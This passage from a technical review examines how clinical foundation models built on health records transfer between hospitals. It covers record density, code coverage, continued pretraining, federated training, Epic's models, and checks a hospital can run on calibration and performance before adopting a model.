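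This shows that the model could run on another country's records at very large scale. Readers cannot tell from the word "validated" alone how much accuracy the model lost, or how it compared with a model trained in Denmark.

Delphi-2M is also less exposed to differences in record density than most models in this report. Lyu and colleagues describe its clinical input as a history of diagnoses, so more frequent blood tests don't lengthen it. The two countries could still differ in how readily doctors diagnose and code a disease.

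### Blood pressure and the frequency of measurement

In *When Validation Fails*, Azam and Singh (2025) tested a conventional model across sites and found that the sites differed most in measurement frequency. They trained a combination of decision-tree models on 7,167 intensive care patients from MIMIC-III and tested it on 1,060 from eICU. The models estimated a patient's average blood pressure from other vital signs, laboratory results and similar information.

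They measured performance with

R² = 1 − (mean squared error / variance of the outcome).

R² is 1 for a perfect model and 0 for one that predicts the average for everyone. For systolic pressure, the higher number in a blood pressure reading, the model's R² fell from 0.248 in MIMIC-III to −0.024 in eICU, slightly worse than predicting the average eICU pressure for every patient.

Azam and Singh also compared the distribution of each input between the databases. The distance between the two distributions, W, was 427.8 for the number of vital-sign recordings per day, 13.0 for urea nitrogen (a marker of kidney function) and 9.4 for heart rate. W appears to be the Wasserstein distance, which for a single variable is the average gap between the distributions at matching percentiles. For example, W would be 10 if every eICU patient had 10 more recordings a day than the MIMIC-III patient at the same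 percentile.

This distance has the same units as the variable. Counting recordings per hour instead of per day divides W by 24, giving 17.8, which is only a little above the distance for urea nitrogen. Counting them per minute gives 0.3, the smallest of the three. The ranking therefore doesn't show that measurement frequency differed most. Dividing each distance by the variable's standard deviation at the source hospital would remove the units and make the comparison fairer.

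Even so, a distance of 427.8 recordings a day is large in practical terms. If it reflects a uniform shift, one database has an extra recording about every three and a half minutes. Automatic filing from monitors could produce a difference this large, but nurses entering values by hand could not. W has no sign, so it does not show which database has more recordings.

A large difference in an input may not be what causes a model to fail. Azam and Singh trained another version without measurement frequency, using 16 inputs available in both databases. Its R² also fell below zero, from 0.214 to −0.115. Record density could still have had an indirect effect, because the inputs included the standard deviations of heart rate and other vital signs, which can change when a hospital stores readings every few minutes instead of every hour.

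The paper treats the R² of −0.115 as evidence that the restricted model transferred worse than the full one. The reported errors cast doubt on this. The typical error (root mean squared error) was 17.32 mmHg for the restricted model, lower than the full model's 18.69. Rearranging the formula gives the variance of blood pressure among the test patients:

18.69² / 1.024 ≈ 341 for the full model, and

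17.32² / 1.115 ≈ 269 for the restricted model.

The two tests must therefore have used different patients or outcomes, so their R² values are not directly comparable. Both values still indicate that the models failed to transfer.

Azam and Singh tried two repairs, but neither used blood pressures from eICU, so the results give little evidence of what a target hospital could achieve with its own outcomes. Linear recalibration, fitted to MIMIC-III patients, raised R² from −0.170 to 0.024. Giving more weight to MIMIC-III patients who resembled those in eICU left R² at −0.141.

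### Which predictions held up

The AUROC for predicting death in hospital stayed high in all three tests of frozen foundation models that have a separate result for it: 0.852 for the Stanford model at Columbia, 0.878 for the Boston model in Chicago, and 0.883 for the SickKids model on MIMIC-IV. But high scores can make the losses look smaller than they are. At Columbia, the Stanford model ranked 14.8% of patient pairs wrongly, about a quarter more than the local model's 11.7%. The Boston model's share rose by a similar proportion, from 9.8% in Boston to 12.2% in Chicago.

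Results were less consistent for outcomes that depend on hospital decisions. The AUROC for long stays was 0.031 lower with the borrowed model at Columbia, where a local classifier could adapt to the hospital's discharge practice. It fell by 0.132 in Chicago, where the classifier came from Boston. By contrast, TWICE predicted discharge from intensive care better than the supervised model when both were transferred to eICU. The largest losses at Columbia were for rare diagnoses, though these estimates are also the least certain.

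None of these studies isolates the effect of record density. At Columbia, the codes and patients differed as well as the amount of recording. In Chicago, the period and patients also differed. The TWICE test excluded several types of input and the hospitals with the sparsest records. The blood pressure model failed with and without measurement frequency as an input. None of the researchers removed data from the fuller hospital's records to match the other hospital's density and then reran the same pretrained model.

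## Tests of further training on local records and of training across many hospitals

A hospital with enough records can continue pretraining another institution's model on them. The most encouraging results for this approach come from *A Multi-Center Study on the Adaptability of a Shared Foundation Model*, which tested Stanford's CLMBR-T-Base on records from SickKids and MIMIC-IV. This is the same model that could process only a quarter of UK Biobank's events.

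The researchers predicted eight outcomes: death in hospital, a stay of at least a week, readmission within 30 days, and five abnormal laboratory results, such as very low sodium. They compared the Stanford model, before and after continued pretraining, with a model of the same design pretrained from scratch on local records and with boosted decision trees trained on counts of each patient's events. They also exchanged models between SickKids and MIMIC-IV. For every foundation model, they trained a logistic regression on local outcomes.

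The table gives mean AUROCs. The last two rows are calculated from the results for each outcome.

| Model | SickKids | MIMIC-IV |
|---|---|---|
| Boosted trees, trained locally | 0.855 | 0.807 |
| Stanford model, frozen | 0.880 | 0.828 |
| Stanford model, continued pretraining | 0.901 | 0.848 |
| Foundation model pretrained locally | 0.900 | 0.850 |
| The other hospital's model, frozen | 0.851 | 0.782 |
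| The other hospital's model, continued pretraining | 0.886 | 0.820 |

The Stanford model's lead over the boosted trees was not statistically significant at either hospital when the model was frozen (P = 0.18 and 0.23), but it was significant at both after continued pretraining (P = 0.002 and 0.006). The frozen model was significantly worse than the locally pretrained one (P = 0.008 and 0.014), and continued pretraining closed that gap.

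Transfer also depended on the source hospital. Stanford's pretraining data cover both adults and children, which may be why its model transferred better than the SickKids and MIMIC-IV models. The SickKids model lost more performance on MIMIC-IV, where records are much fuller, than the MIMIC-IV model lost on SickKids data. But the patients' ages also differ, so record density may not be the reason.

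### Rare and common outcomes

The frozen model's lead over the boosted trees comes largely from rare outcomes. At SickKids, its AUROC for very low sodium was 0.925, against 0.783 for the trees. Only 92 of 37,960 patients had this outcome, so the test set contained about 14 cases. Excluding very low sodium reduces the average lead from 0.027 to 0.011. On MIMIC-IV, the whole lead comes from readmission and high potassium, which had about 39 and 56 test cases. The two models performed equally on average over the other six outcomes.

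Boosted trees predicted long stays, the most common outcome at both hospitals, better than the frozen model did, by 0.051 and 0.039. They still predicted them better after the model underwent continued pretraining.

The trees' calibration suggests that they performed poorly on rare outcomes. Very low sodium affected only 0.24% of patients at SickKids, but the average gap between the trees' predicted risks and the actual risks was 1.3 percentage points. A gap that large requires an average predicted risk of at least 1%, more than four times the actual rate. Overestimating every risk doesn't change the ranking of patients, but it raises doubts about how strong a baseline the trees were.

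### How many local records and labels it takes

The researchers repeated both kinds of pretraining on smaller samples of local records. For comparison, the frozen model scored 0.880 at SickKids and 0.828 on MIMIC-IV.

| Share of local records used | SickKids, continued | SickKids, from scratch | MIMIC-IV, continued | MIMIC-IV, from scratch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.879 | 0.794 | 0.828 | 0.762 |
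| 1% | 0.876 | 0.837 | 0.830 | 0.815 |
| 10% | 0.887 | 0.875 | 0.838 | 0.836 |
| 40% | 0.898 | 0.891 | 0.844 | 0.845 |
| 100% | 0.901 | 0.900 | 0.848 | 0.850 |

The paper concludes that continued pretraining needs 60 to 90% less local data than pretraining from scratch. The 90% comes from SickKids, where continued pretraining on a tenth of the records was not significantly worse than a local model trained on all of them. The 60% comes from MIMIC-IV, where reaching the same standard took 40% of the records. But a non-significant difference does not establish equal performance, and the adapted model at SickKids still scored 0.013 lower. If the adapted model had to score within 0.002 of the full local model, it would need about 40% of the records at SickKids and about 80% at MIMIC-IV, reducing the savings to 60% and 20%.

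In the smallest samples, with 1% of SickKids' records (at most 16,000 patients), continued pretraining did no better than leaving the model frozen. A hospital of that size would gain a lot from using an existing model instead of training its own, but apparently nothing from adapting the existing model's weights.

The study also found that, with only 128 labelled examples, the adapted model performed about as well as boosted trees trained on every available label. It scored 0.850 against the trees' 0.855 at SickKids, and 0.798 against 0.807 at MIMIC-IV. Where there were enough cases, half of the 128 patients had the outcome, so for an outcome that affects 1% of patients, a hospital would have to review about 6,400 admissions to find the 64 cases. The researchers also chose each classifier's settings using the full validation set, which a hospital with only 128 labels would not have.

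The frozen model's advantage shrank as the number of labeled examples grew. On MIMIC-IV, it led the boosted trees by 0.048 with 128 examples, but with 1,024 it trailed them by 0.007, which was not a significant difference.

### Matching a local model with fewer events

The Stanford model processed 50.9% fewer events than the local model at SickKids and 30.9% fewer at MIMIC-IV, because its vocabulary lacked the codes for the others. Continued pretraining kept that vocabulary, so the adapted model dropped the same events. At SickKids, the adapted model still matched the local model, which processed about twice as many events per patient.

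The dropped events may have mostly repeated information found elsewhere in the record. Or they may have been useful, but pretraining on 2.57 million Stanford patients made up for their loss. The study does not distinguish between these explanations.

### Why the Columbia result looks so different

At Columbia, another frozen Stanford model scored below the conventional baseline on 13 of 14 tasks. The two studies share three outcomes. The table shows the frozen Stanford model's AUROC minus that of each local alternative, calculated from the studies' published figures. The Columbia figures come from the benchmark's first version, *FoMoH*.

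| Comparison | Columbia | SickKids | MIMIC-IV |
|---|---|---|---|
| Death, against local foundation model | −0.031 | −0.027 | −0.019 |
| Long stay, against local foundation model | −0.031 | −0.032 | −0.034 |
| Readmission, against local foundation model | −0.035 | 0.000 | +0.005 |
| Death, against conventional model | −0.059 | +0.048 | +0.006 |
| Long stay, against conventional model | −0.082 | −0.051 | −0.039 |
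| Readmission, against conventional model | −0.048 | −0.009 | +0.076 |

For predicting death and long stays, using a model pretrained elsewhere instead of one pretrained locally reduced performance by about the same amount at all three hospitals. The studies differ mainly in how well the conventional models performed. Even the foundation model pretrained at Columbia did worse than its baseline on most tasks, while the one pretrained at SickKids outperformed the boosted trees by 0.045 on average.

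One likely reason is the number of cases. The boosted trees at SickKids learned to predict death from about 150 deaths, whereas Columbia's baselines had up to 100,000 labelled examples per task. The results for long stays fit this explanation, because all three hospitals had plenty of cases and the conventional model did better at each. But the number of cases can't be the whole explanation, because with only 100 examples per task, Columbia's baseline still had a slight lead over the Stanford model, while at SickKids the frozen model led by 0.066 with 128 examples.

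The choice of tasks also made Columbia's average worse. Eleven of its 14 tasks predict a new diagnosis, and the largest losses were for leukaemia and lupus. The eight SickKids and MIMIC-IV tasks include no diagnoses, and five of them predict laboratory results during a single admission.

Data mapping could have contributed. The researchers converted SickKids and MIMIC-IV records to the OMOP format that the Stanford model expects, but Columbia's codes overlapped very little with Stanford's. Poor overlap should hurt a borrowed model more than a local one, yet the borrowed model's loss relative to a local foundation model was no larger at Columbia for predicting long stays and only slightly larger for predicting death. Overlap may have mattered more for rare diagnoses, where one missing code could remove the main clue.

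The two Stanford models also have different architectures (one is a transformer and the other uses Mamba). Neither study tested the other's model, so the effect of this difference is unknown.

### Pooling three health systems

Training on several hospitals' records could prevent a model from learning one hospital's habits. Burkhart, Solo and colleagues tested this with 122,251 intensive care admissions from the University of Chicago, Northwestern Medicine and MIMIC-IV in *Federated generative event models for tokenized electronic health records* (2026). They predicted 12 outcomes after the first 24 hours, including death, ventilation and abnormal laboratory results.

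The paper first tested each hospital's model at the other two hospitals, whose records were not used to pretrain it. The foundation models averaged 0.810 at their own hospitals and 0.785 at the others, a loss of 0.025. Boosted trees fell from 0.793 to 0.715, a loss of 0.079. The paper concludes that foundation models are far more portable.

The comparison favours the foundation models, because each had a logistic regression trained on the target hospital's outcomes, while the boosted trees were used without retraining. A hospital with labels for that regression could also train its own boosted trees. Locally trained trees scored 0.793, slightly better than a foundation model from another hospital with a local classifier.

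The new study also helps to explain the near-failure in the earlier Boston-to-Chicago test by Burkhart and colleagues, where the AUROC for later ventilation was 0.610. In the new study, the model pretrained in Boston scored 0.793 on that outcome in Chicago, close to the local model's 0.822. Unlike the earlier test, the new study used a local classifier and included only patients who had entered intensive care on the first day, so a full record no longer indicated intensive care. First-day records in Chicago were 1.8 times as long as in Boston, compared with four times in the earlier test.

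The remaining differences in record density did not predict the losses well. The loss was largest, at 0.040, for transfer from Chicago, which had the densest records, to Boston, which had the sparsest. Transfer from Boston to Chicago led to a loss of only 0.017.

Pooling all three hospitals' records raised the mean AUROC from 0.810 to 0.816, a small gain for several times as much data. Burkhart, Solo and colleagues suggest that records from elsewhere can be redundant for a particular hospital, or even conflict with its own. Three hospitals may also be too few, since Pike's evidence that monitoring patterns can transfer came from models trained on about 200 hospitals.

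Legal restrictions often prevent hospitals from pooling records. In federated training, each hospital trains a copy of the model on its own patients and sends only the weights to a central server. The server averages the weights, giving larger hospitals more influence, and returns the result for another round. After ten rounds, the federated model scored 0.011 to 0.024 below a model trained on pooled records for the same number of passes. Training for 50 rounds instead of 10 brought no improvement.

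The team then trained a federated model at two hospitals and tested it at the third. It generally beat models pretrained on a small local sample, but local models matched it once they were pretrained on roughly 3,000 admissions. The federated model's score at each hospital stays the same regardless of the local sample size, so its classifier was apparently trained on all of that hospital's labels. A new hospital with only a few hundred admissions would probably benefit less from it.

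### Epic's models

Epic, a large supplier of hospital record systems, has trained models on data from far more hospitals. *Generative Medical Event Models Improve with Scale* (Waxler, Blazek and colleagues, 2025) describes Epic's CoMET models, which have up to a billion parameters and were pretrained on the records of 118 million patients from 310 health systems. Across 78 tasks, the models generally matched or outperformed supervised models built for each task, although they fell short on diagnoses after a change in cholesterol treatment.

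These results do not test transfer to a new hospital. Waxler and colleagues randomly assigned 90% of patients to training and 10% to testing, so a typical test patient came from a health system that had also supplied training patients. In *Curiosity-0826-4B*, Nagarathnam, Benham and colleagues (2026) trained the successor model on 172 million patients and also split the data by patient.

Splitting the data by patient is a reasonable test of average performance at hospitals already in the network, but an average over 310 systems can hide large errors at individual ones. For example, a model's overall calibration can look good even if it predicts too many office visits at half the hospitals and too few at the rest.

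The training data also differ from most hospitals' records. The network merges each patient's records across its members, which fills some of the gaps left by care elsewhere. A hospital that ran the model on its own records alone would give it less complete histories than those it was trained on. CoMET's training also excluded people without at least two in-person encounters within two years, so the training data include few patients who visit once and don't return.

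Record density can distort these models' predictions in another way. Like TWICE, they estimate risk from generated futures. Each future has a limited number of tokens, and the estimate is

futures with the event / (futures with the event + futures that reach the end of the period without it).

Suppose a model generates 100 one-year futures. The event occurs in 20, another 40 reach the end of the year without it, and 40 run out of tokens first. Discarding the unfinished futures gives an estimate of 20 / 60, or 33%. If 4 of those 40 would have gone on to include the event, the correct figure would be 24%. Futures for patients with dense records use up their tokens sooner, so the model would tend to overestimate these patients' risk most. In some tasks, Nagarathnam and colleagues extend unfinished futures several times before discarding them, but they acknowledge that the discarded ones come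 disproportionately from patients with dense records.

Their model does reduce one source of density by keeping only the latest value of each vital sign in each six-hour window. For example, however often a monitor adds blood pressure readings to the record, the model keeps only about four a day.

### What local training can and cannot correct

Differences in outcome rates are the easiest to correct. In the SickKids and MIMIC-IV experiments with few labels, the classifiers learned from samples in which half the patients had the outcome, so their predictions were far too high. The researchers corrected each prediction p using the hospital's actual outcome rate b:

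p′ = p / [p + (1 − p)(1 − b) / b].

If the outcome rate is 1%, a prediction of 50% becomes 1% and a prediction of 90% becomes 8.3%. When the classifier was trained on all the local labels, the frozen Stanford model was about as well calibrated as the locally pretrained models, so good calibration did not require continued pretraining.

Local training can also correct what the model infers from an event. At the hypothetical Hospital B, which orders lactate for everyone, continued pretraining would teach the model to predict the test after every admission. It might also recover information about lactate values that the frozen representation had lost, which a new classifier trained on that representation could not do.

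New codes need a separate step, either mapping them to codes already in the model's vocabulary or adding them to the vocabulary and training the model on them.

Local training cannot restore events that the hospital never recorded. In the earlier example of a hospital that misses half of its diabetes cases, local training would teach the model the correct average risk for patients without a diabetes code. The model still could not tell which of these patients had diabetes unless other entries in their records distinguished them.

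The outcomes can be incomplete as well. If 20 of 100 patients are readmitted within a month, but six of them go to other hospitals, the local record shows a readmission rate of 14%. A model trained on that record would learn to predict 14%, and a calibration check against the same record would not reveal the error.

### Who can adapt a model

Frozen transfer requires the fewest resources, but a hospital still needs enough patients with known outcomes and staff who can convert its data to the model's format. *A Multi-Center Study on the Adaptability of a Shared Foundation Model* lists the cost of this conversion as an obstacle and notes that some institutions lack the resources for continued pretraining.

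The researchers used at most four Nvidia V100 processors, which is modest by current standards, and continued pretraining reached its best model 58 to 70% faster than pretraining from scratch. For a small hospital, a shortage of patients may matter more than computing power, given how little SickKids gained from 1% of its records. Federated training would let a small hospital benefit from other hospitals' patient records, but every participating hospital would need the computing equipment and have to map its data to a common format.

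Hospitals in Epic's network can avoid much of this work by using Epic's models. Epic offers these models only to organisations that contribute data, so a hospital outside the network can't use them.

### Checks before use

Before training anything, a hospital can compare its events per active day with the source hospital's and count how many of its patients have more events than the context window holds.

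The hospital should also calculate code coverage for each type of event and list the most common codes that the foundation model would drop. To test how much the dropped codes matter, it can train boosted trees once on all local events and once on only those that the foundation model can process. If the second version performs much worse, the hospital should map the missing codes before any further training.

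Next, the hospital can compare the frozen model and its local classifier with boosted trees trained on the same patients, testing both on more recent admissions. Small hospitals will find it hard to get a clear answer. With 100 cases in the test set and an AUROC of 0.85, the standard error is about 0.02, nearly as large as the loss the comparison is meant to detect. Testing both models on the same patients and starting with a common outcome both reduce the uncertainty.

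The hospital should then check calibration and AUROC separately for light, moderate and heavy users of care, because errors in different groups can cancel out. Suppose a model predicts a 5% risk for 500 light users and 15% for 500 heavy users, and the actual rates are 8% and 12%. The overall prediction and the overall rate are both 10%, although the model underestimates the average risk of light users by more than a third. Grouping patients by active days in the year before the prediction avoids the distortion from short observation periods. For models that generate futures, Nagarathnam and colleagues also recommend checking what share of these futures reach the end of the prediction period, and a hospital can compare that share across the same groups.

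Where possible, the hospital should check a sample of outcomes against an outside source, such as a death registry or insurance claims. Of these checks, only this one can reveal outcomes missing from the hospital's own records.
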